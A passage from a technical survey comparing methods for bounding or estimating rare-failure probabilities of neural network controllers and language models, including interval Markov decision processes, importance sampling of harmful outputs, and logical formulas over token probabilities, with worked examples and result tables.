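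The bounds are on the risk from the worst start state, which can be much higher than the average over all starts. In ten of the 16 finished runs, the lower bound was at least 0.95, which proves that the network is almost certain to fail from some start. The other six gave upper bounds between 0.19 and 0.41, so the experiments don't show whether the method could certify a risk as low as one in a million.

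Checking counterexamples becomes slow when the risk is spread over many unlikely paths. In eight runs the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs didn't finish. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of general-purpose programs, which did far worse. Only one of these programs solved any of the 32 cases. It solved one case in 180 seconds, and the new method solved the same case in under 80.

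### Ranges of probabilities

In an earlier method, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) bound the risk of networks that choose their actions at random. They assume that the environment itself is deterministic and compute the bound for a fixed number of steps. The states are continuous, so each group of states is a region, such as all gaps between 5 and 10 metres at speeds between 26 and 28 metres per second.

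The network turns scores for the actions into probabilities in the same way as a transformer does for tokens. For each region, an optimisation program finds the highest and lowest score that each action can have. Suppose the score for accelerating lies between −1 and 0, and the score for braking between 2 and 3. The probability of accelerating is then at most

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12

and at least

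e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e³) ≈ 0.02

Each transition in the model carries a range like this instead of a single probability, which makes the model an interval Markov decision process. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores for the two actions may never occur in the same state.

A two-state model shows how the ranges become a bound. Suppose the gap to the car in front is either wide or narrow. With a wide gap, the network accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the gap becomes narrow. With a narrow gap, it accelerates with a probability between 0 and 0.05, and the vehicle may collide. Otherwise the gap is wide at the next step. A collision within two steps, starting from a wide gap, requires accelerating twice, so its probability is at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

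For three steps, the program again takes the worst value in each range. With probability 0.3, the gap is narrow after one step, and the risk over the remaining two steps is 0.05. With probability 0.7, the gap is still wide, and the remaining risk is 0.015. The bound is

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.0255

This bound may be far too high, because the coarse model treats all narrow gaps alike. Suppose accelerating causes a collision only when the gap is under 8 metres, where the network accelerates with probability at most 0.001. It accelerates with probability 0.05 only between 8 and 10 metres, where there is still room to brake afterwards. The coarse model combines the highest probability of accelerating with the worst result, although the two never occur in the same state. Splitting the group at 8 metres lowers the two-step bound from 0.015 to 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003.

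Bacci and Parker split a region whenever the range for some action is wider than a chosen maximum. They sample 1,000 states in the region and cut where the network's probabilities change most clearly. The table gives their bounds over seven steps for a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which controls a car's distance from the one in front. In the runs with merging, the program saves time by replacing any new region that lies inside an earlier one with the earlier region.

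| Shape of regions | Widest range | Merging | Regions | Bound on the risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 593 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 1,522 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 |

All five bounds are valid, and the first is 20 times the last. A high bound is not evidence of danger. In another task, a network has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper bound on its risk of failure was 0.63 with rectangles and merging, but 0 with octagons, so the network never fails within those steps. Unlike the predicate method, this method gives no lower bound, so an auditor who had run only the coarse version couldn't have told that the risk was zero.

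Bacci and Parker's method is also seriously limited in the number of time steps it can check. Within three hours, it could typically check no more than 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for a balancing pendulum. Vinzent and colleagues' method has no such limit, but its states consist of whole numbers within fixed ranges.

### Estimates for language models

Both methods were tried on networks with at most 128 hidden neurons, in environments described by a few equations. A language model, with billions of weights and the whole text so far as its state, is far too large for either method. Researchers have instead estimated the probability of rare outputs on the original model, usually without proving how close the estimate is.

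Wu and Hilton gave random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, to small transformers with one, two or four layers, and asked how often the model would rank a given token highest. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion inputs per model and type of input. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times.

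Two of the four estimators use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two parts that both help produce the token. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion.

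Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. The 65,536 samples contain about six or seven extremes of each kind, but probably no sample has both. Recombining the parts across samples gives about 43 joint extremes among the 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, too low if their extremes tend to occur together, and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

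Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton see a reason to keep working on extrapolation. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The ranking is also less favourable to importance sampling than it looks. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

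Parulekar and Liu's own method works in rounds, like the weighted ensemble sampling in the previous section, but it samples the model's internal activity. Each round keeps the samples in which the target token comes closest to being the first choice and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept. The samples come from a distribution fitted to that activity, and the distribution may have the wrong shape at its extremes. This caused some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal text.

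Some methods make estimates without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a formula for the input distribution and approximate the distribution of the neurons' values layer by layer. They track averages, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more precision, similar quantities for larger sets of neurons. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

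These networks had random weights, though, and training may create structure that the approximation misses. Also, the paper's theorem limits only the average error over many random networks, so it isn't a sound bound for any particular one. Wu and colleagues used the same calculation to train a small network to imitate another without drawing any samples. If this worked for trained policies, the surrogate wouldn't depend on unsafe behaviour appearing in the training samples. So far they have shown it only for imitating a network with random weights.

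Angell and colleagues' importance sampling, described earlier, works on much larger models and comes closest to answering the auditor's question. In some settings they let the steered, unsafe version of the model write only the first part of an answer, and in others they mix its token probabilities with the original model's. Both methods keep the samples closer to what the original model would write, which makes the estimate less noisy.

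Some of their estimates are too small to check by ordinary sampling. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and a 1.5 in 1,000 chance when the same request was reworded. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, enough to confirm the second figure but not the first. If the steered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would give, the first figure could be far too low. As they describe it, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the steered model with a random search through whole texts that favours those a judge scores highly, but its experiments measure the readability of children's stories rather than harmfulness.

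### Logical formulas over token probabilities

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelLog, a method that uses a language model's token probabilities to evaluate logical formulas. They designed it to test what models learn from text, not to audit their safety. Each variable in a formula stands for an event such as "'alcohol' is an acceptable next word after 'When driving, it is not safe to drink'". The formula expresses how events should be related, for example that a word acceptable after one sentence should also be acceptable after a paraphrase of it.

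The program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the formula. Suppose a word is acceptable after the first sentence with probability 0.9 and after the paraphrase with probability 0.9. The probability that the two events agree is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This calculation assumes that the events are independent. Richardson and colleagues make the assumption deliberately, because each event comes from a separate query to the model and only the formula connects them. But the two probabilities alone don't determine how often the events agree. If each event has probability 0.9, the probability that they agree could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. If each has probability 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, while the formula gives 0.5. An auditor could report these ranges instead, without assuming independence.

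The event probabilities also differ from the probabilities that the model will write each word. Many words can be acceptable in the same place, so each may have a low probability. ModelLog therefore multiplies a word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible alternatives. With 50 alternatives, a word that the model would write 1% of the time counts as acceptable with probability 0.34. This adjustment is reasonable for testing knowledge, but an auditor measuring how often a model does something would have to use the original probabilities.

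ModelLog evaluated models with up to 14 billion parameters, since each formula needs only two or three token predictions. It found unexpected inconsistencies in a test that used chains such as "a golden retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model satisfied the formulas better than chance in 81% of cases, while the largest one tested did so in 40%. Richardson and colleagues don't conclude that larger models reason worse, because the way a model spreads its probability over related words also changes with size. The method handles only single tokens, so it can't yet evaluate a condition on a whole harmful answer.

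### How these methods compare with a learned copy

| | Learned copy | Sound bound | Estimate on the original | Token-probability formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour the answer describes | The copy's | The original's, in a modelled environment | The original's | The original's, after rescaling |
| Whether the error is known | Only after checks against the original | The risk can't exceed the bound | Partly | Not without knowing how the events are related |
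| Largest networks in the examples | Billions of weights | 128 hidden neurons | Billions of weights | 14 billion parameters |
| Work for a new query | Usually little | Often hours | Usually new samples | A few token predictions |

Even a sound bound on the original network's risk depends on an accurate model of its environment. If a real truck drops packages more often than the model assumes, the true risk can exceed the bound. A bound computed on a decision tree copied from the network has the same problem, and it can also be wrong because the tree differs from the network.

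The error of an estimate computed on the original network is only partly known, because the samples can miss an important kind of rare event. If the estimate is based on the network's internal activity, taking more samples also doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how that activity is distributed.

The main practical reason to use a copy is the size of the original network. Ctrl-G's largest HMM was distilled from a language model with 7 billion parameters, while the predicate method took two hours on a network with 128 hidden neurons. This comparison overstates the copy's advantage, because nobody has shown that the HMM's answers are close to the language model's.

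A copy's advantage on new queries depends on what changes. If only the permitted risk changes, the predicate method can reuse most of its work. Vinzent and colleagues tested six limits on one of the networks with 64 neurons per layer. Separate runs took about two hours each, while a single run covering all six took 2.1 hours. A new definition of "unsafe" requires new predicates and probably a new search. The interval method spends most of its time building the model, so an auditor could perhaps mark different regions as unsafe and solve the same model again. A new set of start states or a longer period would still require exploring new regions with the network.
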